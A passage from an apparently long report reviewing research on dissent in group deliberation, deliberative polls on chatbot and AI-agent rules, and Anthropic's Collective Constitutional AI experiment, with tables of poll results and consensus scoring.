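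The benefit of having a member who favored C, the right choice, was much larger and more certain. Of the 42 groups with such a member, 26 chose C. That member had no special information and couldn't have proved the case alone, and a vote before discussion would never have produced a majority for C. The experimenters could not assign this preference at random, so they had to rely on students who picked C even though their information sheet made it look unpromising. Those students may have been unusual in other ways, such as being more persistent.

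The amount of disagreement made little difference to the decisions. Groups with a lone dissenter succeeded 44% of the time, and groups with a three-way split succeeded 43% of the time. An AI company looking for flaws in its draft rules may therefore gain a lot from the first outsider who disagrees, and less from a full range of opinion. But the company won't know in advance which dissenter is right, and inviting several makes it more likely that at least one is.

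### How disagreement changed the discussions

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had two explanations for the benefit, and they tested both by coding the videotapes. Psychologists call such intermediate steps mediators.

The first was discussion intensity, meaning how long a group talked and how much of its information it used. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with about 15 for groups without it. The groups with dissent also mentioned more of the available information (71% against 54%) and came back to each item about twice as often. In one group without dissent, the members named their preferred candidates, found that they all agreed and stopped without mentioning a single fact. Members of groups with dissent could later recall between nine and ten facts per group that they had learned from each other, compared with about five in groups without it.

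The second was discussion bias, the tendency to dwell on facts that everybody knows or that support the speaker's own view. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is perfectly balanced, groups that agreed scored 0.63 and groups with dissent scored 0.55, so disagreement removed more than half of the imbalance.

Both changes were associated with more talk about candidate C, and groups that talked more about C were more likely to choose C. When the researchers put both mediators into one statistical model, only intensity seemed to matter. But they doubt that intensity is enough, because groups in several earlier experiments had discussed more without deciding better. The videotapes aren't enough to settle this, because the experimenters varied who disagreed with whom but not how long or how fairly the groups talked.

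If dissent helps only by making discussion longer and more thorough, a company drafting an AI rule could skip the dissenters and give its own staff a longer meeting with a checklist of facts to cover. If dissent also makes people more willing to hear facts that count against their views, a longer meeting of people who agree would not be a full substitute. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that people who agree might deliberate more like people who disagree if their group expects criticism or their leader invites it, but their experiment didn't test this.

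### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

An organisation with no dissenters can appoint a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that this and similar techniques improve group decisions. But they add that these techniques also impose a structure on the meeting, and that this structure may explain the improvement.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, has long argued that someone playing the role of a dissenter is a poor replacement for someone who actually disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case, then read arguments they believed came from other people but which the researchers had scripted. Two of these people shared the participant's preference for a low award. In some versions, a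 third argued for a high award and was presented either as sincere or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter, with identical wording in both cases. Participants who faced the devil's advocate tended to think of further support for the view they already held.

One obvious objection remained, that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view matched the assigned role, one whose real view contradicted it, and one whose real view nobody knew. They also counted and graded the solutions people produced, instead of only listing participants' thoughts. The sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates. It seems to matter that the other person might be persuaded, or might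 persuade you. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, makes the similar point that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

Schwenk's review and Nemeth's experiments are compatible, since a devil's advocate could be better than nobody and still worse than a real opponent. Assigned roles can also bring more facts into the discussion. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, compared free discussion with an advocacy procedure and found that the advocacy groups discussed more of the facts everyone knew and more of the facts only one member knew. For an AI developer, assigning an employee to attack a draft is therefore a reasonable way to collect objections. It is a less reliable way to make the drafting team reconsider, because they know the employee will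 go back to normal work whatever the team decides.

Sincere dissenters face social disapproval that role-players mostly avoid. Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor (2017), in *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, studied 92 student groups at a Dutch university that had worked together for a semester. At the end, each group arranged twenty concepts from the course into a map and drew the links between them. Groups that reported more minority dissent drew richer maps, but only where members felt at least an average level of acceptance from the others. Where acceptance was low, dissent made no detectable difference. Members of groups with more dissent also felt less accepted, so dissent may reduce the acceptance that makes it useful. These are correlations from questionnaires, and causation could run in either direction. Still, an outside critic who joins a company's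 drafting meeting for one afternoon probably starts with less acceptance than a student has after a semester.

### Like-minded groups and mixed groups

Even when no answer is known to be right, researchers can measure which way discussion shifts people's opinions. The best-known pattern is group polarisation, in which people who lean the same way lean further in that direction after talking to each other.

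*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Residents of Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met in groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and residents of conservative Colorado Springs discussed the same issues separately. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, which widened the gap between the two cities. The sample was small, but the experiment shows that discussion among like-minded people can polarise them. It included no mixed groups, so it doesn't measure how much difference a few dissenters would have made.

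Groups can also shift because one side's arguments are easier to make. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) found that more than 500 mock juries systematically awarded more money than their median member had favoured before deliberating. They attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Discussions of AI rules could have an asymmetry too. It may be easier to describe one frightening misuse than the many small benefits of a permissive rule. In a company under commercial pressure, it may instead be easier to describe the customers a strict rule would annoy. Including dissenters wouldn't necessarily correct this, because the jurors disagreed about the amount and still moved in one direction.

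The Finnish political scientists Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä reported a more reassuring result in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015). They sorted people by their views on immigration and assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. Those who opposed immigration became more tolerant of it even when they talked only with other opponents, and the like-minded groups did not polarise in the way the Colorado result would predict. The Finnish groups had briefing material, trained facilitators and rules for respectful discussion. These are the most likely reason for the difference, though the two experiments also differed in country, topic and design. If so, a well-run meeting can protect like-minded people from some of the harm of having no opponents present, although it can't supply the facts that only an opponent would know.

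*How Much Disagreement Is Good for Democratic Deliberation?* (2015), by Kevin Esterling, Archon Fung and Taeku Lee, studied a large public event on health-care reform in California, where the organisers assigned participants to tables. Participants rated the discussion highest at tables with moderate ideological disagreement, and lower where people nearly all agreed or were very far apart. The pilot-hiring experiment found no such optimum, but its members disagreed about a candidate they had read about only half an hour earlier. Disagreement about health care is tied to political identity, as disagreement about political persuasion by AI often is. But people's satisfaction with a discussion is a doubtful guide to its quality, because a table where a dissenter exposes a serious flaw may be less pleasant than one where nobody notices it.

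### Debating first, then deliberating

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separated hearing both sides of an argument from talking it over. Their paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a proposal for supervising advanced AI in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a less capable judge decides who is right. They recruited 507 people online to judge claims about little-known science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed.

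In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges who read a short debate between two AI debaters improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, still a modest score on questions with two possible answers. Judges who questioned a single AI adviser, whose assigned answer might be true or false, showed no real change (51.3% to 48.8%). Opposing arguments therefore helped people correct themselves, even though the same AI model argued both sides by assignment. This doesn't quite contradict Nemeth, who compared sincere with assigned dissent, whereas Carro and colleagues compared two assigned advocates with one.

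Some judges then discussed the question in small groups, with a neutral coordinator who ended the discussion after three to ten minutes. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, so deliberation added nothing. When the researchers instead combined judges' answers by majority vote, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, and 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. The researchers call voting the best method for groups. But they calculated the votes from existing answers instead of running a separate trial, and they scored voting by group and deliberation by individual, so the small gap is weak evidence that voting works better. A safer conclusion is that a few minutes of conversation may not add much once people have heard both sides from well-prepared advocates. All the judges in a group had read the same debate, so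 they had few facts to share that the others didn't already know.

The researchers also ran panels of AI models as judges and found that requiring agreement did harm. Three copies of one model were right 49% of the time before deliberating towards a consensus and 44% afterwards. Judges in the minority gave up their answer 54% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25% of the time when it didn't. When agreement wasn't required, minority judges who had been right gave up their answer more often than those who had been wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, however, improved from 58% to 64%. People may not conform as readily as copies of a model do, but these results are a reason to avoid panels of identical models when AI systems deliberate on draft rules.

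### Preparing people to disagree

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ways for people to prepare for a group discussion. The researchers assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one of three policies by text. One of the policies concerned a norm for AI, whether police should use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. The researchers instructed the chatbot not to push participants towards either side. Other participants wrote answers to similar questions alone, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

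An AI model then scored every message on the Discourse Quality Index, a standard measure that gives higher scores for giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for common ground. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations above the control group, which puts about 62% of them above the typical control group. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

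The gain from preparation was 0.38 standard deviations in groups whose members disagreed. In groups with no opposing views, preparation made no difference, and the discussions were poorer in general. Li and colleagues ended up with one-sided groups unintentionally, because too few people took one side on some topics. More than half of the groups discussing public broadcasting were one-sided, so part of the difference between the two kinds of group may be due to the topic.

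Total opinion change was about the same in all three conditions, even where the discussions were better, but those who had used the chatbot did more of their rethinking before the meeting. The researchers also didn't measure whether any group reached a better decision, and a group can give respectful, well-argued reasons for a bad policy. Some of the best-scoring messages did move towards workable rules. One participant accepted the benefits of facial recognition but objected to scanning everyone in public, and proposed searches after an incident, with a warrant, which is specific enough for a police force to follow.

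### From hiring pilots to writing AI rules

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could tell their groups that one candidate was clearly the best, but nobody can tell a panel on political persuasion that one rule is clearly the best. Stasser and Titus used a weaker standard that is easier to apply to AI norms. They called a candidate "best" if most of the information the members held between them supported that candidate, and they accepted that this might not be the correct choice in any deeper sense. An observer could interview the members of a drafting group separately, list the facts that only one member knows, and later check whether the group discussed those facts and whether the draft deals with them. This would test whether the rule is informed without requiring anyone to decide whether it is right.

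The hidden-profile results seem likely to apply fairly well to the factual half of the persuasion dispute. Knowledge about tailored messages is scattered among model testers, campaign staff, election officials and the people who receive the messages, and a team that agrees early has little reason to look for it. The experiments also suggest an easy precaution, which is to collect what each person knows before anyone announces a preference. They are much less useful for the half that concerns values. If everyone knows the same facts but weighs free speech against manipulation differently, there is no hidden profile to uncover.

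The participants' stakes are a more serious obstacle than the missing answer. The students in the pilot experiment earned nine euros and a chance to win a music voucher, and they had no reason to withhold facts. A campaign consultancy that knows which tailored messages win votes may regard this knowledge as a trade secret, and it would have to share it with people who want to ban the practice. The results therefore apply more readily to lay panels and to experts who are free to speak than to delegates with an interest to protect.

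In the experiment on hiring an airline pilot, every group had to be unanimous, so a single student could have blocked the decision. The slowest group still agreed within 55 minutes, but none of its members stood to lose anything if the airline hired the wrong pilot.

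## Deliberative polls on AI, measured against control groups

In deliberative polls, the participants are a cross-section of the public instead of students, and they discuss proposed rules for real products instead of an imaginary pilot. There is no known right answer, so researchers measure how much participants' opinions change compared with those of a control group.

Meta has sponsored a series of these polls under the name Community Forums. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, designs and analyses them. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the results question by question.

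### From the first survey to the second

The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 4,000 adults in each country and asked whether they would join an online discussion. About a third said yes. The organisers randomly chose 3,974 of these volunteers to invite to the forum and 1,502 to serve as a control group. In the first survey, before anyone had read a briefing, people rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

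Participants then received briefing material, checked by an advisory committee, that gave arguments for and against each proposal. They met by video in groups of typically five to twelve people, with software in place of a human facilitator. The software gave each speaker up to 45 seconds, prompted people who hadn't spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil, and moved to the next proposal when the group voted to. Each group then drafted and ranked questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a session for all participants. After several rounds, participants took the survey again.

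The control group answered both surveys but had no briefing, discussion or access to experts. Researchers need this group because people's answers change even without deliberation. Some people think more about a question after being surveyed about it, some answered carelessly the first time, and some see a news story between the surveys. If participants' average rating of a rule rises by 0.9 points and the control group's rises by 0.3, the estimated effect of the forum is 0.6 points.

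That estimate combines the effects of the briefing and the discussion, because the forum had no briefing-only group. It also had no groups of like-minded participants, so the effect of dissent can't be isolated.

Another problem is that only 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who don't, and weighting the results by age, gender and education can't fully correct for this. This seems to have mattered little in Brazil, Spain and the United States, where the two groups' initial ratings differed significantly on at most three proposals. In Germany they differed significantly on 13 of 36. For example, German participants were initially a full point more opposed to romantic use of chatbots than the controls were, so the controls are a poorer guide to what those participants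 would have thought without the forum.

### Which rules gained and lost support

The table gives the percentage of participants in favour of each of six proposals before and after the forum. A dagger (†) marks proposals for which participants' average rating changed significantly more than the control group's.

| Proposed rule for chatbots | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
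| Use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | 42 → 30† | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38† | 44 → 34† |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83† | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88† | 67 → 78† |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62† | 47 → 52 |
| Use the user's emotional cues to offer support, if the user is informed | 64 → 68 | 67 → 76† | 58 → 69† | 55 → 61 |
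| Allow any use, including romance, if users are informed | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37† | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Give answers some people might find offensive, if users are informed | 56 → 50† | 41 → 42 | 48 → 51 | 45 → 51 |

Deliberation most clearly changed people's views on consent. They became less willing to let a chatbot use their old conversations without telling them, and more willing if it told them and let them delete the record. Both shifts were larger than the control group's in three countries and were in the same direction in Germany. No other proposal showed a reliable effect in more than two countries.

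Some apparent effects of deliberation disappear when participants are compared with the control groups. In all four countries, participants turned significantly against chatbots that seem as human as possible without informing the user, but their shift was significantly larger than the control group's only in Brazil. In Germany, the average rating fell by 0.69 points among participants and by 0.50 in the control group, which heard no arguments. In the United States, participants' support for humanlike chatbots that do inform the user rose from 47% to 52%, but the control group's average rating rose more than theirs.

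Chang and colleagues compared 36 proposals in each of four countries, and 30 of the 144 comparisons were statistically significant. If the forum had no effect, about seven would be significant by chance. So the forum did change opinions, but about four-fifths of the comparisons show no detectable effect. Chang and colleagues reply that an unchanged opinion is also worth knowing about, because participants kept it after hearing the counterarguments. That is fair, although the survey can't distinguish participants who weighed the counterarguments from those who ignored them.

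The same briefing could also move people in opposite directions. One proposal was that chatbots should draw on the views of international organisations even where these conflict with local ones. Support fell from 70% to 62% in Brazil and rose from 47% to 55% in Spain, in both cases by more than in the control group. The gap between the two countries narrowed from 23 points to 7, although the two groups had never spoken to each other.

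### From ratings to a usable rule

A company that wanted to follow these results would still have to make choices of its own. After deliberation, 78% of Brazilian participants wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, with no romance, but 64% agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they like within the law. At least 42% must have supported both proposals, and a chatbot can't follow both. Participants in a deliberative poll rate each proposal separately, so they don't have to notice the conflict.

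Some of the proposals are also too vague to decide a case. "AI chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default" won majorities in all four countries, but two readers could easily disagree about whether a particular joke breaks it. A proposal to tell users when they first register that they are talking to a bot is clear enough for two readers to agree on whether it was followed. After deliberation, it was the most popular disclosure option in all four countries, though only narrowly in Spain and the United States, and it won a majority in none of them. Support for a reminder with every answer fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain, perhaps because people had pictured what that would be like.

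Several proposals also stated a benefit within the rule itself. Participants judged whether a chatbot should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience", and whether it should use conversational tactics to draw out people's deepest thoughts and feelings "to offer the greatest potential support". A critic might have written "to keep the user talking for longer" instead. This wording could easily inflate the level of support, but it shouldn't distort the estimated effect of deliberation very much, because the control group read the same words. The changes in support are therefore safer to rely on than a statement such as "71% of Brazilians approve".

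Some participants learned basic facts about AI, but many finished without knowing them. The share of American participants who could say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (present made-up information as fact) rose from 34% to 50%, and in Brazil from 25% to 33%. Only 24% of American participants could say what kind of data language models learn from. The experts and briefings had covered this material, so a weekend may not be long enough for people new to it.

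None of the proposals dealt with political persuasion. The two closest were about whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise their answers, and a campaign would need the same information to tailor a message. After deliberating, 32% of Germans supported this use, against 65% of Brazilians. When the proposal required the user's permission, the figures were 58% and 83%. The forum had no detectable effect on support for either proposal in any country. Requiring permission would do little to resolve the persuasion dispute, since the user who gives permission isn't the voter who receives the tailored letter.

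### People who use chatbots and people who don't

About 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or something similar before the forum. Non-users were generally more cautious, and Chang and colleagues conclude that users and non-users usually moved towards each other. The American results fit this conclusion best. American users had been 20 to 30 percentage points more favourable than non-users to letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, and such gaps narrowed slightly as both groups shifted. In Germany, the gaps narrowed most on that question and on offensive answers.

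The pattern was weaker elsewhere. In Brazil, the gaps that narrowed did so largely because non-users became more permissive. But on offensive answers, Brazilian non-users withdrew their support while users didn't, which produced the largest gap between the two groups. In Spain, users and non-users also moved slightly apart on offensive answers, and a 15-point gap on humanlike chatbots hardly changed.

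Chang and colleagues didn't compare these subgroups with the control group, so some of the convergence might have happened without deliberation. Many non-users also tried a chatbot before the second survey, raising the share of participants who had tried one by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country. Trying a chatbot may have changed their minds as much as listening to people who already used one.

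Other divisions grew. Brazilian men were 7 points more favourable than women to humanlike chatbots before the forum and 14 points after it. Among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by about 30 points, to close to the level among the oldest participants, but the younger group had only about 50 people.

### Did people change places or move together?

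Averages hide much of what happens to individuals. If half the supporters of a rule become opponents and an equal number of opponents become supporters, the average doesn't move. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, therefore re-examined the 2023 data and Meta's 2022 forum to see whether individuals had switched sides. The 2022 forum was much larger, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, but it concerned bullying, moderation and surveillance in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), not rules for AI.

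Their measure is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Suppose five people rate a rule from 0 to 10, and their ratings could then change in either of two ways.

| | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dina | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| After, if everyone moves halfway to the average | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| After, if people change places | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The final ratings are the same five numbers in both cases, so the average and spread don't distinguish them. Five people form ten pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that switched, divided by ten. When everyone moves halfway to the average, all ten pairs keep their order and tau is 1. When people change places, Ana overtakes Ben, and Carl overtakes both Dina and Eva. Seven pairs keep their order and three switch, so tau is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. A complete reversal would give −1.

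Tau was lower among participants than in the control group on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 (97%) and on 41 of 44 in 2023 (93%), so deliberation consistently reshuffled opinions. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people reconsidered their views, because if everyone had merely drifted towards the group's average, they would have stayed in the same order relative to one another.

But the extra reshuffling was small. On the typical question in 2023, tau was 0.385 in the control group and 0.327 among participants, which means that about 31 in every 100 pairs switched order without deliberation and about 34 with it. In 2022, the figures were about 35 and 38. Most of the reshuffling therefore comes from the ordinary instability of survey answers.

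Fatigue probably isn't the main explanation for the lower tau. Tired participants who answered at random after a long weekend would also lower it, but random answers tend to spread ratings out, and in 2023 participants' ratings bunched together more than the controls' did. We still can't tell from a lower tau whether people changed their minds for good reasons.

Goyal and colleagues also measured disagreement, using the variance of the ratings. In the control groups, the variance nearly always fell slightly. Among participants, it rose on 28 of the 71 questions about the metaverse (39%) but on only 4 of the 44 about AI (9%), and it fell by more than 10% on 20 of the AI questions. Deliberation can therefore increase disagreement, but it mostly reduced disagreement about chatbots.

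This is more encouraging than the wider literature. In *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed eighty papers and, according to Goyal and colleagues, found that about as many reported more polarisation as reported less. That count gives small experiments the same weight as large ones, and researchers define polarisation in many ways. The split may also partly reflect who took part, since like-minded groups are the most prone to group polarisation. The Meta forums assigned people to rooms at random.

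### What persuaded people

The researchers could not link participants' statements to the survey questions in either Meta forum, so for that analysis they used *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 poll of 617 participants from 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. Its 116 small groups discussed electoral reform, climate policy and the economy. A language model scored 6,232 statements for whether the speaker supported the proposal, whether the statement included examples or anecdotes, and whether it added anything new.

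Participants' ratings shifted toward the views expressed in their group. If a group's statements were on average halfway between neutral and supportive, its members' ratings rose by 0.8 points more than in a group whose statements were neutral overall. The ratings of people who said nothing about a proposal shifted in the same direction, though somewhat less. The link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but raising new points made no detectable difference to it.

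The apparent conflict with the hidden-profile experiments, where groups succeeded only if someone brought up facts that the others didn't know, may come from differences between the two settings. Participants in a deliberative poll have all read the same briefing, so they have fewer private facts to reveal, and the researchers measured whether opinions changed, not whether they improved. Goyal and colleagues also warn that their measure of novelty may be too crude. The result for anecdotes fits Sanders's view that deliberation should make room for personal testimony.

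The poll had no control group, and it is unclear whether the discussion persuaded people or the briefing had already won them over, leading them to speak in favour. If the discussion did persuade people, the mix of opinions in each room matters a great deal. A lone dissenter with a good example might persuade several listeners, but a room that happens to be mostly supporters will probably become more supportive whatever the proposal's merits.

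### From chatbots to agents

Meta's third forum, in October 2024, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports 1,033 controls. The participants considered 19 proposals. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, they wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, and they were less comfortable with an agent that completes tasks without showing what it is doing. The preference for notice and control appeared again with a different technology and in five other countries.

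In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in what Stanford calls the first Industry-Wide Forum, which involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance, and some also served on the expert panels. This gave the companies' critics a way to influence what participants read, although they did not vote on the companies' rules.

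Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to adapt to local culture by asking users about their norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent and objected to agents inferring culture from location or language.

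The final-approval rule is more useful than most of the 2023 proposals. A developer could build it, and it identifies a condition under which cautious people would accept something they otherwise oppose, which is the kind of compromise deliberation should produce. But Stanford's and Meta's summaries describe these opinions without percentages or a comparison with a control group, so they don't show how many people changed their minds or whether the discussion was the reason. A survey that only listed the safeguards might have found the same opinions.

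Stanford announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies and a broader agenda. When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab invited papers that summer for a symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, it listed only the 2025 poll among its earlier ones.

One poll has dealt directly with legislation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which covers algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as jobs, healthcare and housing. Both groups had controls. This is a better model for AI norms than a poll on general principles because participants could react to drafted provisions. But with 52 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the Colorado sample could reveal only large shifts.

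### What the sponsors did afterwards

Before the 2023 forum, Meta promised in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) that the forum would "inform future product and policy considerations". After the results came out, Meta said only that its teams had been reviewing them to help plan future work (*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, 2024). Stakeholders evidently wanted to know more, since Meta agreed after the 2024 forum to disclose more about how it acts on the results, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

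Meta now says it publishes updates on implementation in its Transparency Center, and that public input may influence several decisions over a long period. Influence spread out in this way would be hard to check. Meta's summary of the Industry-Wide Forum, updated in March 2026, lists what participants wanted but no product or policy that changed as a result. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the deliberations "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that Cohere heard support for what it was already doing.

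A convincing record would show the old rule, the finding and the new rule, and would include some changes that went against the company's interests. In the 2023 results, between 73% and 78% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to be limited to friendly companionship. Adopting that rule would be an obvious test, because it would be expensive for a company that makes money from emotionally engaging chatbots. Adding a button for deleting old conversations would be much weaker evidence, because companies have legal and commercial reasons to offer one anyway.

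The sponsor can also influence a poll before it starts. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 poll. The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* describes a study by Malkin and Alnemr that examines who sets the purpose and remit of deliberation commissioned by technology companies. Meta may also gain goodwill whatever it does with the results. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, for example from 66% to 75% in Spain.

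A government can turn a poll's results into binding law, and Taiwan may have done so. In 2024 it held a deliberative poll on using AI to protect the integrity of information, and it later passed a law on online advertising. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists the poll among its projects. The order of events doesn't show that the poll led to the law, because officials may already have planned the measure and used the poll to test or defend it. One could settle the question by comparing a draft of the bill from before the poll with the text that passed, and looking for a provision that participants had asked for and that the draft lacked.

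## Experiments that turned public input into rules for AI models

An AI developer can test the effect of public input by training one model on rules from its staff and another on rules from the public, then comparing how the two behave. This is a cleaner test than comparing drafts of a law from before and after a poll. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran this test in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since tried other ways of turning many people's opinions into a single text. Participants in all these projects disagreed about some things, so each project needed a procedure for handling conflicting opinions, which is the part of the design that matters most to a dissenter.

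### A constitution by vote

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had produced junk answers. The filter also removed many people AI would affect. In March 2023, about four in ten Americans had not heard of ChatGPT.

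Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on, but don't discuss them. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but AI agents can now have email accounts, and whether they should report their users is contentious.

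Polis sorts voters into opinion groups using a table of their votes, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Principal components analysis finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them to place everyone on a map, where people who voted alike are close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups, in this case two.

To select statements that both groups accepted, the researchers gave each statement *s* a score called group-aware consensus:

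GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*), multiplied over all opinion groups *g*

P(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated chance that a random member of group *g* agrees with the statement. With two groups of equal size, the score works like this:

| Support in group A | Support in group B | Average support | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 0.38 |
| 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

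The statement in the first row is more popular overall than the one in the second, but it scores lower because a low figure in either group reduces the product.

Only the third statement would have entered the constitution. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought their training method was more likely to work on a text of similar length. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, which requires just over 85% support in both groups, or about 72% in one group if everybody in the other agrees.

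Three researchers then merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI model uses such principles to choose between possible answers, and its choices serve as feedback for the model being trained. The finished text had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution.

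### Protecting minorities or selecting bland rules?

The formula protects a sizeable minority from rules it dislikes, because the size of a group doesn't affect the score. If 95% of a group of 900 people and 40% of a group of 100 support a rule, almost 90% of all participants are in favour, but the score is only 0.38. Each group has close to a veto, since a statement fails if more than about 28% of its members disagree or pass.

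But a minority can use this power only to block rules, not to get a rule that it needs and the majority considers unnecessary. The formula also protects only minorities that appear as a separate group on the map. If a tenth of the people in each of two groups strongly oppose a statement and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the statement passes comfortably. The few participants in the Collective Dialogues trials who thought it was always wrong to restrict certain answers could easily be in this position.

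The public constitution also contains some bland principles, which favour the response with "the most good qualities", the "most acceptable" response and the one that is "more convenient". Two readers would struggle to agree on which answers break these principles. Others are more useful, such as one on being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which had no close match in Anthropic's text.

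The most divisive statements simply dropped out. The paper gives two examples, one that AI should put the common good above individual preferences and one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both themselves, as deliberately controversial opening statements. Neither was acceptable to both groups, so the constitution doesn't settle the question, and participants had no opportunity to look for a narrower rule that both sides could accept. (A statement against training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion also failed, but because of low support overall.)

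The researchers emphasise how little polarisation they found. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the shares who agree and disagree with a statement. The median score was 0.25, which a statement would get if 85% agreed and 10% disagreed. Their suggestion that public participation could "transcend partisan divides" seems too optimistic, because it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful or honest. As they acknowledge, people may accept a principle and still disagree about how to apply it. None of the 75 principles mentions political persuasion.

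### How the two models compared

The researchers trained a "Public" model on the new constitution and a "Standard" model on Anthropic's, with the same data, settings and random seed.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

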